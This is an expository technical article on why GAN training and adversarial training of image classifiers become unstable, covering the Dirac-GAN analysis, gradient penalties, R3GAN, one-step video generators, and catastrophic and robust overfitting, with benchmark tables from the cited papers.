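The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces ℓ(t) with t and limits how steep the discriminator can be. In the Dirac-GAN, this gives the game xy with the discriminator's slope y confined to an interval such as −1 to 1. The best slope is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so it jumps as the generator crosses the data. The discriminator's gradient is x, which is tiny near the crossing, so a fixed number of discriminator steps cannot make the jump. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would restore convergence, but this takes so much computation that it is rarely done in practice.

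WGAN-GP, a popular successor, replaces the hard limit with a penalty that pulls the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1. DRAGAN uses a similar penalty around the real data. Both still reward the discriminator for having a nonzero gradient when the generator already matches the data, so the generator keeps moving away from the solution. R1 and R2 avoid this by pulling the gradient towards 0.

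Adding random noise to all samples before the discriminator sees them, known as instance noise, passes the test. The noise blurs the single data point into a distribution, so a steep discriminator now misjudges many real samples and pays for it. With noise of variance s², the eigenvalues are

ℓ″(0)s² ± √(ℓ″(0)²s⁴ − c²),

and their real parts are negative because ℓ″(0) = −¼. The rotation vanishes once s² reaches 2. R1 and R2 are approximations to this kind of noise, a link that became useful again when GANs grew very large.

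A method that fails on the Dirac-GAN can still be useful. WGAN-GP, for example, trained many good image generators, though Mescheder and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for its success.

### Mode collapse and late collapse

In practice, these instabilities appeared mostly as mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. The ordinary GAN loss trains the discriminator only to separate real samples from generated ones. If a single boundary does that, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across the boundary wherever that is easiest, without matching the rest of the data. Sun and colleagues showed that the loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. Mode collapse therefore comes partly from the objective, and a method that only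 stops the players from circling does not cure it.

Early remedies were often ad hoc. The StyleGAN family of face generators, for example, gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect a generator that produces near-copies. In a test with 1,000 kinds of image, adding this measure to an earlier GAN raised the number of kinds it reproduced from 857 to only 881.

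Larger networks produced better images but failed in a different way. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) introduced BigGAN, which reached an FID of 9.6 on 128×128 ImageNet images, down from a previous best of 18.65. But training collapsed late in the run, so Brock and colleagues had to stop early and use the weights from before the collapse. At collapse, the largest singular values of the weight matrices exploded; these values measure how strongly each layer can stretch its input.

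### Other stabilizers and their measured gains

In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator, and the practice spread quickly. Their convergence proof assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously with the generator, but Mescheder and colleagues point out that this is false for the Dirac-GAN. Fiez and Ratliff nevertheless found that separate learning rates improved image generation in their tests.

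Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix of the discriminator by its largest singular value, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. A small convolutional GAN trained this way had a published FID of 29.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.2 for WGAN-GP. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020) retrained the spectrally normalized GAN with their own code and found that it got worse in the second part of a long run.

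Qin and colleagues argued that the continuous motion of a GAN usually converges near a Nash equilibrium, and that training fails because the discrete steps of gradient descent follow this motion too crudely. Their demonstration game is the penalized matrix above with c = 1 and g = 0.1, for which simultaneous GDA is stable only with steps below 0.1. Over 200 updates with a step of 0.2, GDA increases the distance to the solution about sevenfold, while Heun's method, which averages the gradients at the current point and at a trial point, reduces it to about 13% of its initial value. Extragradient also uses a trial point, and Qin and colleagues describe it as an approximation to such higher-order methods.

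The image experiments used RK4, a fourth-order method that evaluates the gradients four times per step, but training took less than twice as long. The table gives the best FID score during each run, followed by the score after a million updates. Adam is the usual optimizer for GANs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, larger network | ImageNet, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 21.71 / 26.16 | 15.97 / 23.98 | 37.05 / 41.07 |
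| RK4 | 17.66 / 18.05 | 11.85 / 12.50 | 26.16 / 28.42 |
| RK4 with Adam's step sizes | 17.47 / 23.20 | 12.11 / 20.32 | not reported |

RK4 alone barely deteriorated, and adding Adam's step sizes brought the late decline back. This is good evidence that the optimizer contributes to late failure, but it doesn't show that discretization is the whole cause. Qin and colleagues also penalized the discriminator for the squared length of the generator's gradient. In the Dirac-GAN that gradient is about cy near the solution, so the penalty is approximately a multiple of y², like R1. When they strengthened the penalty, RK4's advantage over ordinary GDA steps shrank.

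Their claim that purely rotational motion cannot occur in neural GANs also seems too strong. They argue that the discriminator's loss on real data does not depend on the generator and so supplies some curvature. But changing the discriminator's slope in directions that lead off the data does not change that loss, so it supplies no curvature in those directions.

In *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020) penalized the generator for the squared length of the discriminator's gradient. The generator's gradient is that of the max function only if the discriminator is at its best response, which is essentially never true after a limited number of updates. The penalty steers the generator towards places where the current discriminator is already close to optimal. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is about c²x², so it pulls the generator directly to the data. Munk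 et al. reported better FID on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10, with a different GAN objective and architecture for each.

### Where trained GANs end up

Until 2019 the evidence for rotation came mainly from small games. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for it in trained networks. They drew a straight line through parameter space from a run's random starting weights to its best-performing weights, and measured the angle between this line and the two players' gradients. If the end point only attracts, the cosine of the angle changes sign abruptly as the line passes it. If the players circle the end point, the gradients are perpendicular to the line far away and run along it close to the end point, so the cosine has a bump there.

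They trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using both WGAN-GP and the non-saturating loss on each. With the non-saturating loss, the generator maximizes the log-probability that the discriminator assigns to its samples being real, because the original loss gives it weak gradients when its samples are poor. The bump appeared in every case, and the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian had large imaginary parts. With WGAN-GP the eigenvalues lay farther from the imaginary axis, which may help explain its good results despite its failure on the Dirac-GAN.

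Most of the training end points looked stable and the samples were good, but none of the end points was a local Nash equilibrium. The generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, so it could have lowered that loss by moving in some direction while the discriminator stayed fixed.

A small game from the same work explains how a saddle can hold the players. The generator has two parameters, a and b, and the discriminator has one, y. Each minimizes its own loss:

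generator: (b − ya − 1)² − ½(a + yb − 1)²
discriminator: y(5a + 4b − 9).

At a = b = 1 and y = 0, both gradients vanish. With y fixed at 0, the generator's loss falls if a moves away from 1. But if a rises, the discriminator lowers y, and the term (b − ya − 1)² then grows and penalizes the move. The downhill direction turns as the generator moves along it. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays in place if the rotation is fast enough.

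A generator with negative curvature in its own parameters can still be at a local minimax point, as the minimizing player is in the earlier quadratic game −x² + 5xy − y², so failing the Nash test is only weak evidence against a solution. This does not account for every run, because with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10 the discriminator was also at a saddle point and so had not found even a local best response. Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium at all. Their doubt seems justified for GANs, since the discriminator is not used after training and success is measured by the samples.

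Berard and colleagues' evidence is limited because they chose each end point for its performance and computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. They also found some unstable end points that performed as well as stable ones. Rotation was present, but reducing it by adding extragradient steps to Adam only slightly raised the inception score, a measure that rewards varied and recognizable images. Plain Adam sometimes ended at unstable points.

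### R3GAN: a loss that replaces the tricks

By 2025 most image generation had moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Huang and colleagues argued that GANs were better than their reputation, and built R3GAN to support this. Its loss has two parts, one to reduce mode collapse and one to stabilize training.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic pairing loss depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real sample and a generated one. The generator can no longer succeed by moving its samples across a single decision boundary, because each is compared with particular real samples. Sun and colleagues showed that this loss has no local minima that correspond to dropped modes. GDA can still fail to converge, however. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample scores 0, so the paired loss is ℓ(xy), and the players circle the equilibrium as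 before. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the unpenalized loss can fail to converge on data of this kind, and that adding R1 or R2 makes it locally convergent under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

They then tested the loss on the benchmark with 1,000 kinds of image. The last column measures how unevenly the generator covers those kinds, with 0 meaning perfectly even coverage.

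| Loss | Kinds of image produced | Divergence from even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss with R1 | training diverges | – |
| Paired loss with R1 | training diverges | – |
| Ordinary loss with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired loss with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

R1 alone satisfies the theorem's conditions, but training with it still failed, and with the paired loss no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. The Dirac-GAN cannot show why, because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere. A neural network can be flat at the real samples and extremely steep at the generated ones, and early in training the two sets are far apart. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradients at generated samples exploded. The theorem is local and applies only once the generator is already close to the data, and R2 helps the generator get there.

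With a stable loss, Huang and colleagues could remove StyleGAN2's tricks to test whether they were necessary. They trained each version on 256×256-pixel photographs of faces until the discriminator had processed 5 million real images. Each network had at most about 25 million parameters.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 as published | 7.52 |
| All its special features removed | 12.46 |
| New loss added | 11.65 |
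| Modern residual network in both players | 9.95 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, and the new loss accounts for less than one point. The ablation therefore shows that a GAN can reach the same quality without the tricks if its loss is stable enough to allow modern networks, not that a better loss makes better images. Even the stripped version trained stably, but it still used the R1 penalty and a small learning rate, and it avoided momentum and normalization layers. Huang and colleagues report that dropping these precautions often makes training fail. They knew of the case for negative momentum but used none, to avoid tuning another setting.

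After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On CIFAR-10 it scored 1.96, against 2.42 for StyleGAN2 with data augmentation. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels it scored 2.09 with a single pass through the network, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, needed 79 passes to reach 2.23. StyleGAN-XL had lower (better) scores on several of these datasets, but its discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. FID also relies on such a classifier, so StyleGAN-XL's scores overstate its image quality.

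R3GAN's recall, a measure of diversity, was 0.59 on ImageNet, higher than the 0.48 of BigGAN's deeper version but below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

### Adversarial post-training of video diffusion models

GANs also returned as a final training stage for diffusion models. A diffusion model can take minutes to produce a few seconds of high-resolution video because it runs a huge network dozens of times. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) turned such a model into a generator that runs the network only once. The generator and discriminator each had 8 billion parameters, making this one of the largest GANs on record.

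The standard R1 penalty is impractical at this size. Computing it takes one backward pass for the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input, and training on it takes a second backward pass through the first. The software that splits large models across processors, saves memory and speeds up attention did not support this. Lin and colleagues instead added a little Gaussian noise to each real sample and penalized the squared difference between the discriminator's outputs with and without it. If the noise e has variance v, then

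D(x + e) − D(x) ≈ e · ∇D(x),

and the average square of this is v|∇D(x)|². The cheap penalty therefore approximates R1, and in the Dirac-GAN, whose discriminator is linear, the two agree exactly. Lin and colleagues used a weight of 100 with a variance of 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos, equivalent to weights of 1 and 10 on the squared gradient.

Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss fell to zero almost immediately, and the generator produced images of a single plain colour. Even with the penalty, adversarial training that started directly from the diffusion model collapsed, so Lin and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model in one step, using a squared-error loss. This generator's images were blurry, but it was a usable starting point. The discriminator started from the original diffusion model's weights. Pretraining fits the theory well, since convergence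 guarantees for penalized GANs hold only near a solution.

Lin and colleagues ran the adversarial stage for only 350 generator updates on images, stopping before quality began to decline, and for only 300 on video, using 1,024 GPUs. BigGAN had also required early stopping.

Human raters compared the one-step model's output with the original diffusion model's 25-step output, and the score is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. For images, the one-step model scored +37% on visual fidelity, −13% on structural correctness and −8% on following the text prompt. For two-second videos, it scored +10% on fidelity and −39% on structure. Because the discriminator learned from real footage, the generator could surpass the diffusion model in realism. Lin and colleagues suspect that a single pass lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of scene. If so, the structural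 errors come from a limit of the network, and better optimization might not remove them.

### Failures in later video work

*SeedVR2* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to restoring degraded video, again with about 16 billion parameters in the two networks. The low-quality input gives the generator a rough guide to what it should produce, and there was no mode collapse at the start, but quality deteriorated after some 20,000 iterations. Switching to the paired loss from R3GAN and adding a noise-based version of the R2 penalty prevented this late collapse. On a benchmark of 40 videos, the two changes lowered the perceptual error LPIPS from 0.310 to 0.278 after 20,000 iterations, but they were made together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The final model still struggled with heavy degradation and very large motion, and sometimes oversharpened clean input.

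*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) points out that a GAN constrains only the distribution of the outputs, so a generator may match noise to samples in many ways and drift between them. Adding a loss that keeps each output close to its input noise singles out one matching, the optimal transport map. According to *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), these models still suffer from vanishing gradients, which occur when the discriminator separates real from generated samples too well and leaves the generator with almost no signal. They depend on the R1 and R2 penalties, on altering the discriminator's training inputs and on resetting the discriminator.

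Whether a GAN needs penalties can also depend on how much its generator produces at a time. In *One-Forcing*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model that generates video piece by piece, each piece in one step and conditioned on the earlier ones. They combined a GAN loss with distribution matching, which moves the generator's output distribution towards that of a larger diffusion model. When the model produced one compressed frame at a time, training was stable without R1 or R2 and finished in 200 iterations. When it produced three at a time, training needed both penalties and took 750 iterations. The one-frame model scored 83.76 on the VBench video benchmark, and the three-frame model scored 81.60. Feng and colleagues think that shorter pieces make it easier to attribute the discriminator's output for the whole video to individual predictions, but they did not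 test this explanation separately.

They also examined a rival method with an ineffective discriminator, which compares the generator's output with the same model's output when it uses one more step, instead of with real video. The gap between the discriminator's scores for the two averaged 0.001, compared with 1.53 in their own training. A solved GAN would have a gap of zero because its discriminator could not tell the samples apart. Here, however, the reference videos were almost as flawed as the generated ones, and the rival method scored 79.12. A near-zero gap is therefore a good sign only if the discriminator compares the output with real data.

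*AAD-1* (2026) reports instability and motion collapse (generated videos losing their movement) in a model that produces several frames per step. The remedy again combines a better starting point with a stronger adversary. Training begins with distribution matching alone, and then a discriminator judges the whole clip using both past and future frames, while the generator uses only past frames. Fast motion, complex structures and long videos still cause failures. The adversarial stage used five-second clips, so the discriminator was not trained on the errors that build up over longer ones.

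## Adversarial training of classifiers with an approximate attack

In a GAN, the discriminator keeps its weights from one step to the next, so it can lag behind the generator, and the two can cycle. In adversarial training, the attack computes perturbations from scratch for each batch of images, and the classifier then trains on the perturbed images. This makes training much steadier, but it works only if the attack finds perturbations that substantially raise the classifier's loss.

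### Projected gradient steps

On CIFAR-10 the standard limit ε on the change to each pixel value is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues trained on each batch as follows:

1. Start each image's perturbation y at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss: new y = y + α sign(∇y f).
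3. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. On CIFAR-10 they used seven rounds with α = 2.
5. Update the weights with an ordinary descent step on the perturbed images.

The search in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained against this attack correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The second figure is its robust accuracy. After ordinary training, the same network scored 95.2% on unaltered images but only 3.5% under the attack.

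### Why the loss falls instead of cycling

In PGD training, the adversary discards its perturbations after every weight update and searches again for each image, so it always responds to the current classifier. This makes PGD training an approximate best-response method. GDA would instead keep each perturbation and move it a little in the next round.

For example, in the game xy with y between −1 and 1, GDA keeps circling. If the adversary always plays its best response instead, the learner moves toward 0 and, with small fixed steps, stays within one step of it.

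The training loss also becomes a useful measure of progress, because it is evaluated at nearly the worst perturbations and so approximates the max function Φ. Mądry and colleagues saw it fall steadily on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Robustness on new images can still decline late in training, a separate problem called robust overfitting.

The approximation is good only if PGD gets close to the true maximum, which is not guaranteed because the loss is not concave in the image. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart, often at nearly right angles to each other, but their losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. Which maximum PGD finds therefore seems to matter little. The test cannot rule out isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient steps rarely reach.

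A second gap comes from the loss. The attack maximizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class, but a higher cross-entropy does not always mean an error. Suppose one perturbation gives probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of two others, while another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second fools the classifier. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher proposes that the adversary instead maximize the margin by which some wrong class beats the true one.

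Adversarial training can also fail when the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, even though ordinary training made them accurate.

### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Training on the worst perturbation seems natural, but the learner wants to lower Φ, and the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Suppose the adversary chooses from a closed, bounded set and ∇x f(x, y) is continuous in x and y. Then Φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

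slope of Φ along h = max of h · ∇x f(x, y) over all best responses y.

If the best response is unique, this reduces to the fact that the gradient of Φ is the gradient of f at that response, which timescale separation relies on.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that if y is any best response and g = ∇x f(x, y) is not zero, then −g is a descent direction for Φ. They showed that the slope of Φ along +g is at least |g|², which is positive, and inferred that Φ falls along −g. This inference is valid for smooth functions, but if there are several best responses, Φ can have a kink and rise in both directions, as |x| does at 0. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) pointed out the error in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and gave a counterexample in which a step along −g raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

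In an example with two weights, two perturbations each give a loss of 1, and the gradients of their losses are (1, 2) and (1, −1). Both losses are linear in the weights. A step against the first gradient with learning rate 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. A step of 0.1 along (−1, 0) lowers both losses to 0.9.

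The steepest descent direction for Φ is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the gradients at the best responses. Here that average is ⅓(1, 2) + ⅔(1, −1) = (1, 0), so the steepest descent direction is (−1, 0).

Exact ties are probably rare, but near ties have the same effect. If the second loss starts at 0.95 instead of 1, the best response is unique and the theorem applies, but a gradient step on the first loss still raises the worst-case loss for any learning rate above 0.05. Near ties should be common, since PGD finds many different perturbations with similar losses. Cevher reports the same pattern.

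The mistake can nevertheless correct itself over several steps. In the example, suppose the adversary picks the worse perturbation each time:

| Step (learning rate 0.1) | First loss | Second loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Against the first gradient | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Against the second gradient | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Against the second gradient | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

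Three steps along (−1, 0) would also have reached 0.7. A single step can go wrong, but the sequence works because the adversary switches perturbations as soon as the other one is worse for the classifier.

Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for a direction that lowers the loss at several perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals. On the usual networks, which have ReLU activations and batch normalization, PGD training still did better, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. The flaw in the corollary therefore seems to matter little in practice.

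Danskin's theorem also requires an exact best response, which PGD doesn't provide. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but that training works well anyway. However, if the attack finds only a perturbation whose loss does not depend on the weights, the learner's gradient is zero, even though a higher-loss perturbation would have given a useful one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this kind of stall.

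Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the training step still lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack found. This is a much weaker guarantee than lowering the worst-case loss over the full set, as training with one-step attacks shows.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Seven-step PGD computes seven gradients per batch before each weight update, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one. FGSM starts from the original image and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This would be the exact worst perturbation if the loss were linear in the image within the allowed range.

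Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM images, and it classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.3%, so the FGSM attack made the images easier to classify. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking.

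One-step training was therefore widely dismissed until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could work if the perturbation started at a random point. They tested each CIFAR-10 network with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts. The third column of the table gives the average size of the training perturbation, which follows from the starting point and the step size.

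| Start | Step size | Average change per pixel value | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 8 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8 | 6 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 6.9 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 8 | 0.00% |

Training with the random start took about 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. Wong and colleagues also tested "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that comes closest to simultaneous GDA. It updates both the weights and the perturbation with a single gradient computation and keeps the perturbation for the next update. It reached 46.18% in 21 minutes.

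The failed runs had some robustness early in training. At some point, their accuracy under PGD suddenly collapsed while their accuracy under FGSM rose, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. With zero initialization, stopping before the collapse gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that the collapse can still occur with a random start, and that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. The table fits this explanation, since both runs that collapsed used perturbations of the full size 8.

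### How one step stops finding bad inputs

A simple curve shows how a network can resist FGSM and nothing else. Let t be the fraction of the full step that the attack has taken, and suppose the loss along the way is

0.1 + 8t(1 − t).

The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the loss is again 0.1. Because this loss is low, training changes the classifier little. PGD with steps of one quarter reaches t = ½ after two steps, where the loss is 2.1. FGSM fails because the loss surface has become so curved that the gradient at the starting point no longer indicates where the loss is high.

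Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in plain FGSM training much more closely, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when perpendicular, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Measured every 50 batches, the cosine started to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, and this was the only reliable warning.

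Pan also measured training loss and robustness along the straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by about 70%. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Training had drifted in a direction in which that loss is almost flat, and nothing pushed the weights back. The true worst-case loss must have risen sharply along the same line, but training that attacks only with FGSM never computes it.

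*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, where a network responds to a particular trigger in its input. This comparison is compatible with a curved loss surface, since a network that recognizes the FGSM pattern has a low loss at the points FGSM produces.

### Remedies and their results

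Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes the network when the loss gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy of it differ in direction. This keeps the loss close to linear, so a one-step attack remains effective. GradAlign prevented the collapse and made training possible with larger perturbations.

Many other methods followed, but their published results were hard to compare because they used different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reran more than 20 methods with the same small network, schedule and data. The next table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The last row comes from Pan and covers four runs.

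| Training method | Main idea | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one full step from the image | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | smaller perturbations | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | stronger noise, no cut-off at ε | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | aligned gradients | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| ELLE | cheaper penalty on curvature | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 min |
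| LIET | attack without label information | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 min |
| NuAT | similar outputs for clean and attacked images | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | multi-step attack | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |
| Coupled outputs with weight reset | return to averaged weights | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 63 min |

Plain FGSM scores 37% instead of 0% because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before a collapse. The best one-step methods match PGD training on this dataset with less than half the computation, but not all of them do as well on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100. There, NuAT reached only 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET and 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging.

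*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated on a few pixels. A sign step fits such gradients badly because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient. The paper's remedy adapts the shape of the allowed perturbation to how concentrated the gradient is, and adds only 2% overhead to FGSM training. Combined with a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs, it reached 49.62% on the same benchmark.

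You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the learner's loss. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's raw class scores, with curvature of at most ½, so the loss on an attacked image is at most

clean loss + (change in scores) · (gradient of the clean loss with respect to the scores) + ¼ |change in scores|².

Minimizing this bound also discourages large changes in the scores. In You and Lee's experiments, minimizing it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD, but lowered it from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM with a random start. The bound covers only the perturbation that the attack returned, so it offers no protection when the attack is poor. You and Lee give a similar explanation.

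Another approach is to repair the collapse after it starts. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that successful fast training depends on keeping the model robust when catastrophic overfitting occurs, not on avoiding it. Following this idea, Pan's method checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every full pass through the training data. If accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average.

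Two of Pan's four runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it, but only one run triggered a reset, and four runs are too few to exclude a substantial failure rate. In the run that triggered it, a threshold of ten points instead of eight made the reset come one epoch too late, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The reset also requires a robust average to return to, which Pan obtained by penalizing differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too.

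### When the learner defeats the search

Adversarial training minimizes f(x, A(x)), where A(x) is the perturbation that the attack returns for weights x. This training loss can become small because the loss is low for every allowed perturbation or because the attack no longer finds the perturbations with high loss, and its value does not distinguish the two cases. The learner's gradient treats the perturbation as fixed, so it does not directly reward making the attack fail, but training can still reach weights where the attack fails.

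More attack steps reduce this risk but don't remove it. In Pan's collapsed networks, robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step attack succeeded on most images. The ELLE results in the benchmark suggest that even longer attacks can fail. Its three runs averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 8.82 points, but the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that deviation, so one network had probably learned to resist PGD but few other attacks.

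The same thing can happen with text. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, applied DDi to a classifier of film reviews. Its accuracy under an attack that replaces words with synonyms rose from 20% to 61%. But the trained model was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, so the attack got little information about which word changes were helping. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that rescales the learner's gradients. They made an ordinary classifier equally overconfident by rescaling its outputs, without adversarial training, and its accuracy under the same attack rose to 59%. When they rescaled the outputs of such models to normal confidence before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

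## Robust overfitting in adversarially trained classifiers

An adversarially trained classifier can become less robust on new images even while the training attack keeps finding effective perturbations. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The decline is gradual and occurs with multi-step attacks, unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training.

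Ordinary classifiers rarely overfit this way. A large network can fit every training image, including hard and mislabelled ones, and further training usually still lowers its test loss. Practitioners therefore tend to train for as long as they can.

### Size and timing of the decline

Rice and colleagues ran PGD training on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and continued training published ImageNet models. They limited either the change to each pixel value or the length of the whole perturbation, treated as a vector. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from their error rates. "Best" is the highest value at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs (passes through the training data).

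| Dataset | Per-pixel limit, best | Per-pixel limit, final | Total-length limit, best | Total-length limit, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The decline in robust test accuracy is closely tied to the learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 run with the per-pixel limit, a wide residual network trained against a ten-step attack, and the learning rate dropped sharply at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy jumped just after the first drop, peaked, and then fell for the rest of the run. Smoother schedules produced smoother curves with the same decline and lower peaks. Wider networks had higher best and final accuracy, but final accuracy remained clearly below the best at every width.

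Accuracy on unaltered images can rise while robust accuracy falls. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between its best and final versions, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.5% to 42.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.6% to 84.7%.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the version of the network that did best during training. Rice and colleagues found that this matched virtually all the reported gains of newer algorithms over PGD training. Their main example was TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. When they ran the TRADES code to completion, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%, so the published result depended on stopping early. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and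 test attack reached 57.7% at its peak.

These comparisons used the test images to choose the stopping point, which can inflate the results, but the bias seems small. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a ResNet-18 scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set.

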